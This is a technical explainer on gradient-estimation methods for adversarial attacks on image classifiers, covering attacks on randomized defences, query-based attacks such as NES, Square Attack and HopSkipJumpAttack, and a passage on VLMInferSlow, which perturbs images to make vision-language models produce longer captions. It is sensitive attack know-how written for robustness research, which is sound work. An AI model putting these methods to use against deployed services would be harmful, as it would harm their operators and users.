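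This plug-in estimate is biased, because the expected logarithm of a noisy average differs from the logarithm of the true average. With $m=1$, it is a sample of the gradient of the average of the logs, which is the less useful loss. As $m$ grows, it converges to the gradient of the log of the average. This fits their experiments on CIFAR-10, where the attack with one copy did worse than ordinary PGD on the underlying network. The attack became stronger with more copies, up to 128, and did not noticeably improve after that.

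They also tested an unbiased alternative. Minimising $\mathbb{E}[F]$ has the same solution as maximising $-\log\mathbb{E}[F]$, so the attacker can drop the logarithm and use the log-derivative estimator for Gaussian noise. This attack was "quite weak" at every sample size they tried, and they suspected the estimator's variance was too high.

The sample sizes support that explanation. With a hard label and a flat boundary, a CIFAR-10 image needs roughly 9,650 samples for signal to equal noise, and the largest batch, 128, was only 1.3% of that. Each query also returns a single number, while each backward pass returns a full gradient with 3,072 components, so the biased estimate starts with far more information from the same batch size.

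The log-derivative estimator was also handicapped because the paper's formula subtracts no baseline. Suppose the true class's probability averages 0.9 across the noisy copies, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean square of the loss is then 0.82, and subtracting the average reduces it to 0.01, which cuts the noise energy about 82-fold without extra queries. The experiment therefore shows that the plain estimator is a poor choice when backpropagation is available, but not how much a good baseline would narrow the gap.

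The plug-in attack was also useful for defence, despite its bias. Salman and colleagues trained networks on the adversarial examples it found. On ImageNet, the share of images with a guaranteed correct label at a perturbation length of about 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%.

### A correct gradient of the wrong loss

A randomized ensemble holds several networks and, for each input, picks one at random with fixed probabilities. By running every network, the attacker can compute the expected loss and its gradient exactly, with no sampling error or missing term. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) shows that PGD with this exact gradient can still fail to find an adversarial example when one exists.

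Suppose, for example, that two linear classifiers are equally likely to be used, their boundaries are perpendicular, and each boundary is 0.8 from the input. A perturbation of length 1 directly towards either boundary crosses it and fools the ensemble half the time. By symmetry, the gradient of the average loss points halfway between these two directions. A perturbation of length 1 along the gradient moves the input only 0.71 towards each boundary and fools neither classifier. A better optimiser might not help, because the halfway perturbation can have the higher average loss. If each classifier's log-odds equal the input's signed distance from its boundary, the average cross-entropy loss is 0.65 for the halfway perturbation and 0.58 for the one that crosses a boundary.

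Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, takes the networks one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be chosen. It finds the shortest step across each network's decision boundary, adds that to the current perturbation, and keeps the result if the ensemble's expected accuracy has not risen. They tested it on pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that Pinot's team had proposed as a defence, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel. With ResNet-20, a single adversarially trained network had 45.7% accuracy under PGD. The pair seemed more robust, with 61.1% accuracy under PGD using the exact expected loss, but had only 40.7% under ARC.

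Restarting PGD from ten random points and keeping the perturbation with the highest expected loss left accuracy at 63.0%, slightly higher than without restarts. On a different ensemble of three networks, accuracy was 43.4% under PGD and 14.9% under ARC.

The log-derivative term cannot help here, because it is zero when the probabilities of choosing each network are fixed. The problem is that cross-entropy is a poor guide to how many networks a perturbation fools. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) works out how much protection random selection can offer with two networks. Random selection helps only on inputs where an attacker can fool either network but not both with the same perturbation, and the share of such inputs must exceed the difference between the two networks' error rates under attack. For example, if the error rates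 are 50% and 60% and the share is 20%, choosing each network half the time gives an error rate of 45%.

### A defence that keeps large activations more often

In stochastic activation pruning, the random draw depends on the input. Dhillon and colleagues averaged gradients computed with each draw held fixed, so their estimate omits the log-derivative term, although they stated that their result holds for any random policy.

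A single activation shows how much this can leave out. Suppose a layer keeps an activation $h$ with probability $q(h)$ and, to compensate for pruning, passes on $h/q(h)$ when it keeps it. The average output is $h$, so its slope is 1. If backpropagation holds the draw fixed but differentiates the scaling factor, the average slope it finds is

$$q\,\frac{d}{dh}\Big(\frac{h}{q}\Big)=1-\frac{h\,q'(h)}{q(h)}$$

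The log-derivative term supplies the missing $h\,q'/q$. Suppose a wide layer makes as many draws as it has activations, and the total of all activations stays fixed. The layer then keeps an activation $a$ times the average size with probability $q\approx1-e^{-a}$, and the fixed-draw slope is $1-a/(e^a-1)$. This slope is 0.84 for an activation three times the average, 0.42 for an average one and 0.05 for one a tenth of the average. The layer rarely keeps a small activation, but when it does, it scales it up to nearly the same value whatever its original size. Increasing a small activation therefore mainly changes how often the layer keeps it, and backpropagation doesn't account for that change.

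Athalye and colleagues attacked this defence by averaging ten fixed-draw gradients at each step, and reported that its accuracy fell to 0%. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) then identified a mistake in the reimplementation that this attack had broken. Unlike the original defence, the reimplementation did not average its output over many runs. To keep its accuracy on clean images, it made twice as many draws per layer as it should have. In the calculation above, doubling the draws would raise the fixed-draw slope for an average activation from 0.42 to 0.69, so the attacker's gradient would have been closer to the true gradient.

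With the mistake corrected, fewer than half of the targeted attacks succeeded at a limit of 0.031 per pixel, even after more than 10,000 steps. Adversarial examples made for the same network without pruning succeeded 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini then kept the pruning in the forward pass but removed it from the backward pass, which reduced accuracy from about 83% to 0.1%.

The single-activation calculation suggests why this worked. Removing the pruning from the backward pass gives a slope of 1, which equals the slope of the average output. In a whole network, the two match only approximately because later layers are nonlinear. Dhillon and Carlini attributed the earlier failure partly to gradient masking, and did not test whether adding the log-derivative term would also have fixed the attack. That term would correct the bias, but every random draw in every layer would add noise to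 the gradient estimate.

### Forecasters that use their own predictions

*Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues, 2020) compared the log-derivative and pathwise estimators directly. Its networks predict a series one value at a time. At each step, the network outputs the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of a Gaussian, draws the next value from it, and uses that value as input for the following step. Changing the past prices changes the probability of every draw.

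Because the draws are Gaussian, the attacker can rewrite each one as

$$y_i=\mu_i+s_i\,\eta_i$$

where $\eta_i$ is standard Gaussian noise that does not depend on the input. The input now affects the values instead of their probabilities, so there is no log-derivative term. Backpropagation with $\eta$ held fixed gives the full gradient of the expected forecast.

They trained networks to predict ten days of stock prices from the previous 241 and used the forecasts to label each stock. The label was "buy" if a 95% confidence interval for the stock's average predicted return lay entirely above a threshold, "sell" if it lay entirely below, and "uncertain" otherwise. The attacker tried to force a chosen label by altering the past prices, using 50 sampled forecasts per gradient and 1,000 steps. At a perturbation size of 0.1, which would allow a change of 1% in each of 100 prices, the pathwise attack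 succeeded in 16% more cases than the score-function attack. It was also better at making a second network underestimate household electricity use.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the log-derivative estimator. The formula Dang-Nhu and colleagues give for it has no baseline. This probably matters little for returns, which are close to zero, but electricity use is always positive, so much of the noise there would have come from its average level. They also chose 50 samples per gradient after testing different sample sizes on the pathwise estimator. Still, one would expect the pathwise estimator to do better when both are valid, since it uses the slope of the forecast and the log-derivative estimator uses only the forecast's value.

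Dang-Nhu and colleagues also forecast prices given some later event, such as a particular price on the tenth day. The log-derivative estimator is also harder to use here because the score function must account for the probability of that event, which can require another round of sampling inside each gradient estimate. They implemented only the pathwise attack for this case.

The pathwise estimator is not always the best choice. Schulman and colleagues warn that it can have high variance in time series where a small early change grows at each step. The forecasts in these experiments covered only 10 days of prices or 24 hours of electricity use.

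### Smooth substitutes for discrete choices

A discrete choice has no exact equivalent of the Gaussian formula, because its outcome jumps as the input changes. Gumbel-softmax gets close. The attacker draws a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each outcome $i$ and computes $g_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$. Choosing the outcome with the largest $\log p_i(x)+g_i$ selects each one with exactly the right probability. The relaxation replaces this choice with a set of smooth weights:

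$$w_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log p_i(x)+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log p_j(x)+g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights are to a discrete choice. At a low temperature, one weight is usually close to 1 and the others are close to 0. The attacker can hold the $g_i$ fixed and backpropagate through the weights, but this gives the gradient of the relaxed classifier rather than the original one.

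The straight-through estimator keeps the real choice in the forward pass and uses a substitute slope in the backward pass. For the gate, the substitute slope can be $p(1-p)$, the slope of its opening probability.

Applying these methods to the gate at $x=0.2$ shows the trade-off. A relaxation needs a loss for a partly open gate, which the real classifier does not define. With $b$ for how far the gate is open, the table uses $b\,x^2+(1-b)$:

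| Estimator | Average gradient | Standard deviation of one sample |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed draws only | +0.220 | 0.20 |
| Gumbel-softmax, $\tau=1$ | +0.054 | 0.14 |
| Gumbel-softmax, $\tau=0.5$ | +0.013 | 0.24 |
| Gumbel-softmax, $\tau=0.1$ | −0.016 | 0.61 |
| Straight-through | −0.018 | 0.20 |
| Both terms, no baseline | −0.018 | 0.48 |
| Both terms, average loss as baseline | −0.018 | 0.25 |

The relaxed gradient has the wrong sign until the temperature is low, and by $\tau=0.1$ it is noisier than the unbiased estimate. Straight-through looks ideal in this table only because the loss is linear in $b$. Writing the loss as $(bx)^2+(1-b)^2$ gives the same values as the original formula when the gate is open or shut, so the classifier is unchanged, but the straight-through gradient becomes $+0.008$, which has the wrong sign. The two-term estimator gives $-0.018$ for either formula because it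 doesn't depend on the loss between $b=0$ and $b=1$.

These biased methods can still work well. A preprocessor that cleans an image usually returns something close to its input, so Athalye and colleagues treat its slope as 1 in the backward pass, which amounts to the straight-through estimator. They found it important to keep the real preprocessor in the forward pass, because using the smooth substitute in both passes was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) combines the same substitution with averaging over ten draws to attack networks that label each pixel of an image. Under this attack, random, non-differentiable transformations of the input no longer made the network more robust.

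A poor approximation of the gradient can also make a defence look much stronger than it is. The defence BaRT applies a series of random transformations to each image. Its designers claimed that it was 24 times as accurate under attack as adversarial training, but they tested it using approximate gradients for the transformations. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) shows that this approximation was ineffective, and re-evaluates the defence with a stronger attack that uses exact gradients wherever they exist.

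Attackers also relax their own random choices. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) uses the Gumbel method in place of REINFORCE to learn which parts of a discrete input to change. This requires a differentiable model.

### When the log-derivative term is unavoidable

An attacker needs the log-derivative term, or a biased substitute for it, when the choice is discrete, its probabilities depend on the input, and there are too many outcomes to evaluate one by one. A hard-attention network, for example, processes only a small part of an image at a time and samples the location at random, with probabilities it computes from the image.

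Suppose the network examines one $8\times8$ patch of a $32\times32$ image and computes the location probabilities from a blurred copy of the whole image. The fixed-draw gradient is zero for the 94% of pixels outside the patch. Changing those pixels can still make the network less likely to choose the patch that shows the object, and only the log-derivative term captures this effect. With 625 possible positions, the attacker could evaluate every one and compute the gradient exactly. If the network examines four patches in sequence, there are about 150 billion sequences of positions, and the attacker has to sample.

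Gumbel-softmax would replace the chosen patch with a weighted blend of many patches. The network may never have been trained on such blends, so its loss on them could be a poor guide to its loss on real patches. An attacker can instead keep the estimate unbiased by using the blend as a control variate, as in REBAR.

Suppose a classifier draws a discrete code $z_1$ from the image and then draws $z_2$ using only $z_1$. Schulman and colleagues show that only $z_1$ needs a score function, since the image can affect $z_2$ only through $z_1$. The attacker doesn't need to know the probabilities of $z_2$. If $z_2$ also depends directly on the image, it needs its own score function, but the attacker can multiply it by just the part of the loss that $z_2$ affects. The baseline for each choice can depend on anything the choice does not influence, including earlier choices. Mohamed and colleagues describe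 software that combines the two estimators, using pathwise gradients for the differentiable parts of a model and score functions for the rest.

Random choices during training do not create the same need. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) studies classifiers trained with REINFORCE, which draw a label for each training image and receive a reward of 1 if the label is correct. Even if the finished classifier draws its label at random, its expected error is one minus the probability of the true class, and a white-box attacker can differentiate that probability without sampling any labels. Language models that sample a long answer word by word are much harder to attack this way, because there are far too many possible answers to sum over.

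## How is the estimator used against a classifier that returns class scores?

An attacker who can see class scores can run PGD almost unchanged by estimating the gradient from queries instead of computing it by backpropagation. The best-known example is the NES attack, which Andrew Ilyas, Logan Engstrom, Anish Athalye and Jessy Lin introduced in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. Most later attacks differ from it in how they choose queries or combine the returned scores.

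### The NES attack step by step

Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label the photograph of a bagel "piano". Let $P(x)$ be the score that the classifier returns for "piano" on the image $x$. One step takes 50 queries:

1. The attacker draws 25 noise images $z_1,\dots,z_{25}$, with an independent standard Gaussian value for every pixel.
2. For each noise image, the attacker queries the classifier at $x+\sigma z_i$ and $x-\sigma z_i$, with $\sigma=0.001$, and records the score for "piano".
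3. The attacker combines the scores into a gradient estimate:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25}\frac{P(x+\sigma z_i)-P(x-\sigma z_i)}{2\sigma}\,z_i$$

4. The attacker moves every pixel up or down by 0.01, according to the sign of its entry in $\hat g$.
5. The attacker returns any pixel that is now more than 0.05 from its original value to that limit.

The gradient is estimated with the Gaussian log-derivative formula and antithetic pairs. If the score is 0.001802 when a noise image is added and 0.001798 when it is subtracted, the slope along that noise image is 0.002. If the service rounded scores to three decimal places, both scores would be 0.002, and the pair would add nothing to the estimate.

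The attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet images against an Inception v3 network, with a random target class for each image and a cap of one million queries. It took a median of about 11,600 queries, or some 230 steps. A pixel needs only five steps in the same direction to reach its limit, so the attack uses most of its steps to correct wrong signs.

One commercial image classifier charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, according to the paper. At that price, a median attack would cost about $22, and one that used the full million queries would cost about $2,400.

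### When only the winning class has a score

Many services return scores only for the highest-ranked classes. For an ordinary picture of a bagel, "piano" will not be among them, so the attacker has no piano score to raise. The same team's partial-information attack therefore starts from a photograph of a piano and gradually turns it into the bagel.

At first each pixel may differ from the bagel photograph by up to 0.5. The attacker estimates the gradient of the "piano" score, takes a step that raises the score, and then tightens the limit by 0.001. If a step would push "piano" out of the visible classes, the attacker halves the step until "piano" stays visible. If the step becomes too small, the attacker loosens the limit and tightens it more slowly from then on.

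*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* tests the hardest case, in which the classifier returns only one label and its score. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of images with a median of 49,624 queries, more than four times the median when the classifier returns all the scores. Tightening the perturbation limit from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes 450 rounds, which alone use 22,500 queries at 50 per round. The figures differ slightly between versions of the paper, but not enough to affect these comparisons.

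The team also used this attack on Google's Cloud Vision service. The service doesn't explain its confidence values, but the estimator can use them as long as they rise and fall with the classifier's confidence in the target. Starting from a photograph of a dog, the team produced an image that looks like a group of skiers but the service labelled "dog" with 91% confidence. "Snow" stayed on the list at 84%. The limit was 0.1 per pixel, twice the limit in the ImageNet tests. The example shows that the attack can work on a commercial system, but the paper gives no success rate or query count for the service.

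### Measuring one pixel at a time

ZOO, the older finite-difference attack, measures the slope for individual pixel values. Measuring every value in a large image would take hundreds of thousands of queries per step, so ZOO measures and updates only some values at a time. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* estimates that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than such methods. The paper did not test NES against ZOO, because ZOO limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change per pixel.

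A later comparison suggests a smaller gap. In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026) ran untargeted NES attacks on Inception v3 with a perturbation limit of 0.05 per pixel. Successful attacks took 1,388 queries on average. For ZOO, they cite an average of 16,800 from another team's rerun, about 12 times as many. The conditions did not fully match, because NES was capped at 10,000 queries, below ZOO's average, and searched low-resolution perturbations.

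The limit on how far each pixel value can move helps explain why NES does better. If the gradient has length 1 and is spread over 268,203 pixel values, a typical value has a slope of about 0.0015. An attacker who uses 50 queries to measure 25 of these slopes exactly, then moves each of those 25 values by 0.01 in the right direction, raises the loss by about 0.0004. An NES step that moves every value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.04, a hundred times as much. Even if the attacker moves the 25 measured values straight to their limit of 0.05, the NES step still raises the loss about 20 times as much.

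This advantage largely disappears under a Euclidean limit. The attacker can then concentrate the permitted change in a few pixels, and measuring the slope for 25 randomly chosen pixels gives, on average, as much information about the gradient as measuring it along 25 random directions.

### Learning a distribution of adversarial images

NATTACK (Yandong Li et al., 2019) uses the same estimator to learn a Gaussian distribution rather than to search for one adversarial image. Samples from this distribution are likely to be adversarial once a function $T$ has mapped them into the permitted set. The attacker estimates the gradient with respect to the distribution's mean $\mu$ from the losses $L(T(\mu+\sigma z))$ of noisy samples.

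The function $T$ uses an S-shaped curve to map each value into the pixel range, then clips the result to the perturbation limit. Clipping makes $T$ flat in places, but the estimator never differentiates through $T$.

Both attacks move the mean of a Gaussian, but in practice they differ in the width of the noise. The NES attack uses noise small enough that its estimate approximates the slope at the current image. NATTACK can use much wider noise because it clips each image to the permitted limit before querying the classifier. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel around the original image and the limit is 0.031, clipping puts about 76% of the pixels exactly at the limit, so the attacker averages over images that use most of the permitted change.

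Clipping also has a drawback, because different samples beyond the limit become the same image and return the same loss. Roith and colleagues measured the effect on diagonal CMA, a related method that also adapts the size of the noise for each pixel. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, diagonal CMA averaged 984 queries with clipping and 840 with a smooth curve that approaches the limit without reaching it.

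### Weighting the samples differently

Consensus-based optimization comes from a separate branch of mathematics, but one version of it is nearly the same as NES. In this version, called consensus hopping, the attacker draws noisy copies of the current image and moves to their weighted average. If lower losses are better for the attacker, the update is

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\sigma\sum_i w_i z_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-\alpha L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\alpha L_j}}$$

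With $\alpha=10$, two copies with losses of 1.0 and 1.2 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 5 to both losses leaves the weights unchanged, so the attacker need not subtract a baseline.

Roith and colleagues prove that, for smooth losses and small noise, consensus hopping and NES both approximate ordinary gradient steps, with errors of similar order. The proof assumes infinitely many samples, but the two methods also behaved alike with 50 samples. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.05, NES averaged 1,823 queries and consensus hopping 1,833, and both succeeded on every image. For both methods, the team took fixed-length steps along the estimate instead of using its signs, which worked better in all their experiments.

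The original form of consensus-based optimization (CBO) is less like a gradient method. It keeps a population of candidate images that drift towards their weighted average, and adds more noise to those further from it. It averaged 494 queries on the same CIFAR-10 task. It also beat NES in untargeted attacks on ImageNet, averaging 417 queries against 1,388 on Inception v3. On another network, VGG-16, half of the successful CBO attacks took ten queries or fewer. Ten queries is a single batch, so for many of these images the random starting points were probably enough to fool the classifier.

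Targeted attacks on ImageNet were harder for CBO. With up to 100,000 queries on Inception v3, it failed on 3.5% of images and needed an average of 14,478 queries on the rest, while NES failed on 1.7% and needed 10,164. Roith and colleagues suggest that CBO's averaging keeps the population away from the edge of the permitted set, where the few adversarial images may lie. They conclude that CBO is uncompetitive in this setting, but their results for VGG-16 are more favourable. There, CBO needed 3,591 queries and NES needed 4,662, at similar failure rates.

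NES does not have the best result for targeted attacks on Inception v3 either. Roith and colleagues cite an earlier paper in which full CMA, which also learns how to combine changes to different pixels, averaged 6,662 queries with no failed attacks.

### Random search and sign estimation

Some attacks don't estimate the full gradient and only check whether a change improves the loss. Square Attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes. It then picks a random square, moves each colour channel inside it to the upper or lower limit, and keeps the change if the loss improves. SignHunter searches for the sign of each gradient entry by flipping the signs for large blocks of pixels, then for smaller ones, and keeping each flip that improves the loss. Under a per-pixel limit, the signs are enough if the loss is nearly linear, because the best perturbation then moves every pixel to its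 limit.

The table shows untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with a limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The query counts cover only successful attacks. Roith and colleagues ran NES and CBO themselves, with low-resolution perturbations, and took the other two rows from the papers that introduced those attacks.

| Attack | Failures | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1.6% | 1,388 | 1,072 |
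| CBO | 1.5% | 417 | 120 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |

Square Attack used about a seventh as many queries as NES and failed less often. The test images and implementations differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Much of Square Attack's advantage comes from knowledge its designers built in. Convolutional networks, which process an image through small sliding windows, are especially sensitive to square patches. On VGG-16 the median attack took one query, so the stripes were enough for at least half of the images. When Roith and colleagues used random squares as the noise in CBO, its mean query count on Inception v3 fell to 227. The choice of which perturbations to try therefore seems to matter more than whether the attacker averages the results or keeps the best one.

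It is less clear whether SimBA outperforms NES. SimBA changes one coordinate at a time, trying a fixed step in one direction, then the opposite direction if the first did not help, and leaving the coordinate unchanged if neither does. The coordinates can be pixels or, in the version tested here, wave patterns that add up to an image. When Roith and colleagues reran SimBA on Inception v3, it succeeded on 86.9% of images and used 2,982 queries per image, counting failures. NES, restricted to broad wave patterns, succeeded on 68.7% and used 5,443. But the comparison is uneven, because SimBA's perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 4.6, while those of NES were limited to 3.0. SimBA's original paper reports 97.8% success at an average length of 3.1, which would clearly beat NES, but the rerun did not reproduce that result.

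Gradient estimation does badly when the effects of small changes are a poor guide to the effects of large ones. In a one-pixel attack, the attacker chooses the position and colour of a single changed pixel. With 10,000 queries on Inception v3, NES succeeded on 2.5% of images and CBO on 7.5%. Differential evolution, which combines candidates from a population, reached 7.1%. Roith and colleagues list $\sigma=0.001$ for NES, with positions scaled from 0 to 1. In an image 224 pixels wide, that is about a fifth of a pixel, so the queries rarely test positions beyond the neighbouring pixels. A larger $\sigma$ for the position might have helped.

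### Searching inside a diffusion model

The ranking changes when the attacker does not search over pixels. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, search over the latent, the compressed image inside a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in stages. They run the model partly backwards from the original photograph, then forwards again, altering the latent at each stage. Each value in the latent may change by up to 0.1 per stage, but there is no limit on how much the final image's pixels may change. The model's later stages help keep the picture natural.

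The comparison covers six attacks with the same budgets, on 1,000 images and eleven classifiers. The table gives the average accuracy remaining after each attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. ZOsignSGD is closely related to NES, but it compares each noisy copy with the current point instead of using pairs. Bandits is the attack from *Prior Convictions* that carries gradients over from one step to the next.

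| Attack | 360 queries | 720 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| Bandits | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% |

Chen and colleagues observe that the strongest attacks change every latent value in each query. SimBA changes one value at a time, so with 60 queries per stage it can alter at most 60 values, and the limit keeps each change small. Coordinate-by-coordinate differences have the same handicap under a per-pixel limit. Square Attack probably does poorly because a square in the latent does not become a sharp square in the picture. The small budget alone is unlikely to explain its result, since it often needs fewer than 200 queries on pixels.

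The generator can also supply information that the attacker would otherwise need queries to obtain. In one variant, the attacker uses one extra query per stage to find the classifier's second-ranked class, and the generator then steers the image partly towards that class. With about 720 queries, this reduced the classifier's accuracy after the ZOsignSGD attack from 12.1% to 6.1%. The images also became less natural by a standard statistical measure, because the steering can add visible features of the other class.

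### Reusing old queries

NES discards each batch of scores after one step, apart from what momentum carries forward. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) instead uses every query so far to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby inputs tend to have similar losses. It uses this model to estimate the gradient at the current image and how uncertain the slope is in each direction.

Each round begins with five queries at the points that should reduce this uncertainty most. GRAPE then takes up to 30 steps, querying after each one and updating the model. Each step follows the direction with the largest expected drop in loss, given that the loss drops. Suppose the model predicts a slope of $-2$ in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and $-0.2$ in another, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both directions have a 97.7% chance of lowering the loss. An earlier method, MPD, uses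 only that probability and would rate them equally, while GRAPE scores them 2.05 and 0.21 and chooses the first.

GRAPE needed an average of 216 queries on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 341 on CIFAR-10, while the closest competitor needed 719 and 1,123. The experiment compared GRAPE only with other Bayesian methods and plain random sampling, so it does not show whether GRAPE beats NES or Square Attack. The attacks were also fairly easy. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 figure is over six times the usual limit. The CIFAR-10 search covered 1,024 values instead of the full 3,072.

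Part of the gain may come from longer steps. On MNIST, replacing MPD's way of choosing and taking steps with GRAPE's, while placing the exploratory queries at random, reduced the average from 827 queries to 371. Placing those queries carefully reduced it further to 216. But GRAPE's steps were ten times as long as MPD's, relative to the size of the permitted set, and Suwandi and Yin do not separate the effect of step length from that of the new rule. The computation also grows with the cube of the number of queries, which would make the method hard to use for attacks that need tens of thousands of queries.

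### Making a model slower instead of wrong

An attacker can use the NES estimator for any goal that can be expressed as a number. *VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses it to make vision-language models, which write text about images, waste computing time. These models produce one token at a time, so a longer answer takes more computation. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and these probabilities serve as the class scores.

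The length of the answer is a whole number, so a tiny change to the image often leaves it unchanged and gives no information, as with a hard label. Wang and colleagues therefore add two goals that vary smoothly. The first is to lower the probability of the token that ends the answer, with most weight on the last few positions. The second is to make the 100 most likely tokens at each position more equally likely, which encourages less predictable and longer text.

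They attacked four image-captioning models released between 2022 and 2024, with a Euclidean limit on the perturbation. Captions became 47% to 128% longer, depending on the model and the set of photographs. Images from two gradient-based attacks, used without access to the target's gradients, changed the length by between $-9\%$ and 18%. Random noise usually had little effect, but it lengthened one model's captions of ImageNet photographs by 43%, compared with 94% for the attack. Part of the attack's effect in that case may therefore come from disturbing the image in any way.

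The attack assumes that the service returns token probabilities along with its text. Without them, the attacker can measure only the length.

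## What can an attacker do when only the label is returned?

The score-query NES attack usually has no differences to measure when the classifier returns only a hard label, but an attacker can still get a graded signal by averaging labels over noise or by finding where the label changes.

### A substitute score built from labels

The label-only attack in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* starts from a photograph of the target class, as the partial-information attack does. To turn labels into a score, the attacker adds noise to 50 copies of the current image and averages how highly the classifier ranks the target:

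$$\hat S(x)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\big(k-\mathrm{rank}(x+\mu\delta_i)\big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of labels the service returns, each entry of $\delta_i$ is uniform between $-1$ and 1, and $\mu=0.001$. If the service returns a single label, the score depends only on the share of copies still labeled "piano". An image is probably further inside the "piano" region if 45 of its 50 copies keep that label than if 30 do. The attacker treats $\hat S$ as a class score, estimates its gradient with NES, and gradually turns the piano image into the bagel image.

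Each gradient estimate needs 50 of these substitute scores, and each score needs 50 queries, so one step takes 2,500 queries. In the first version of the paper, the attack succeeded on 90% of 100 ImageNet images when only the top label was returned, with a median of about 2.8 million queries. That many queries would cost about $6,700 per image at the commercial price quoted earlier. The paper also mentions a limit of one million queries, which can't have applied to this attack because the median is higher. The median is 56 times as high as when the top label's score is also returned, and nearly all of the increase comes from the 50 queries needed for each substitute score.

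Much of this inner averaging is unnecessary because the Gaussian noise in NES already smooths the hard label. The extra queries measure the slope along each random direction more precisely, but the main limitation is that too few directions are sampled. For a flat boundary passing through the current image, spreading the same 2,500 queries over 1,250 antithetic pairs, with one query per noisy copy, would reduce the noise energy in the gradient estimate by a calculated factor of about 35.

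### Estimating a direction at the boundary

HopSkipJumpAttack avoids the inner average by keeping the image at the boundary, where noisy copies fall on both sides. The attacker starts with any image that already has a suitable label and repeats these steps:

1. Search along the straight line between the adversarial image and the original, halving the interval each time, until the image is just on the adversarial side of the boundary.
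2. Query noisy copies of this image to estimate which direction leads further into the adversarial region.
3. Move in that direction, halving the step until the result is adversarial.

The next search pulls the image back towards the original. Suppose the boundary is flat and 1 unit from the original, and the current image is on the boundary but 5 units from the original. If the attacker moves the image 5 units perpendicular to the boundary, the next search ends 1.3 units from the original. If the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.14 with the perpendicular, the search ends at 4.2 units, which is still closer than 5.

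To estimate the direction, Chen and colleagues draw $B$ random vectors $u_b$ of length one and query the classifier at $x+\delta u_b$. Let $\phi_b$ be $+1$ if the copy is adversarial and $-1$ if it isn't, and let $\bar\phi$ be the average of these labels. The estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\phi_b-\bar\phi)\,u_b$$

If six of the ten copies are adversarial, $\bar\phi$ is 0.2. The attacker then sums the directions, weighting the six successful ones by 0.8 and the four unsuccessful ones by $-1.2$. If all ten copies have the same label, every weight is zero.

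This is a log-derivative estimate with the mean label as its baseline. For Gaussian noise, the estimator would average $(\phi_b-\bar\phi)\,z_b/\sigma$. In high dimensions a Gaussian vector $z_b$ has nearly constant length, varying by about 1.3% for a CIFAR-10 image, so replacing it with the unit vector $u_b$ mostly rescales the estimate. The attack discards the estimate's length anyway, using only its direction under a Euclidean limit and its signs under a per-pixel limit. Dividing by $B-1$ instead of $B$ gives the same estimate as a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each label with the mean of the others.

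The baseline matters when the search stops slightly off the boundary and most copies land on the same side. Chen and colleagues prove that the baseline reduces the variance once the average label differs from zero by more than about $1/\sqrt B$, where $B$ is the number of copies. For 100 copies, this threshold is about 0.1.

They also bound the bias in the direction. Let $S$ be the margin by which an image is adversarial, and let $L$ limit how fast the gradient of $S$ can change. For a point on the boundary, the angle between the average estimate and the true gradient satisfies

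$$\cos\angle\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g],\nabla S\big)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{9L^2\delta^2d^2}{8\,\|\nabla S\|^2}$$

If $L$ equals the length of the gradient and $\delta=0.1/d$, the cosine is at least 0.989. This bound accounts only for bias, the error that would remain with unlimited copies. The attack uses 100 copies for its first estimate and $100\sqrt t$ for the $t$-th. For a flat boundary and a CIFAR-10 image, 100 copies give a cosine of about 0.14, so the sampling error is much larger than the bias.

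The bound improves as the noise shrinks, but the noise must be large enough to move the image across the boundary from where the search stopped. A random vector of length $\delta$ moves an image only about $\delta/\sqrt d$ towards or away from the boundary. Chen and colleagues therefore set $\delta$ to about $\sqrt d$ times the search's error tolerance, and choose that tolerance so that $\delta$ is $1/d$ of the distance to the original image. For a CIFAR-10 image, the search then takes about 18 queries, far fewer than the direction estimate needs.

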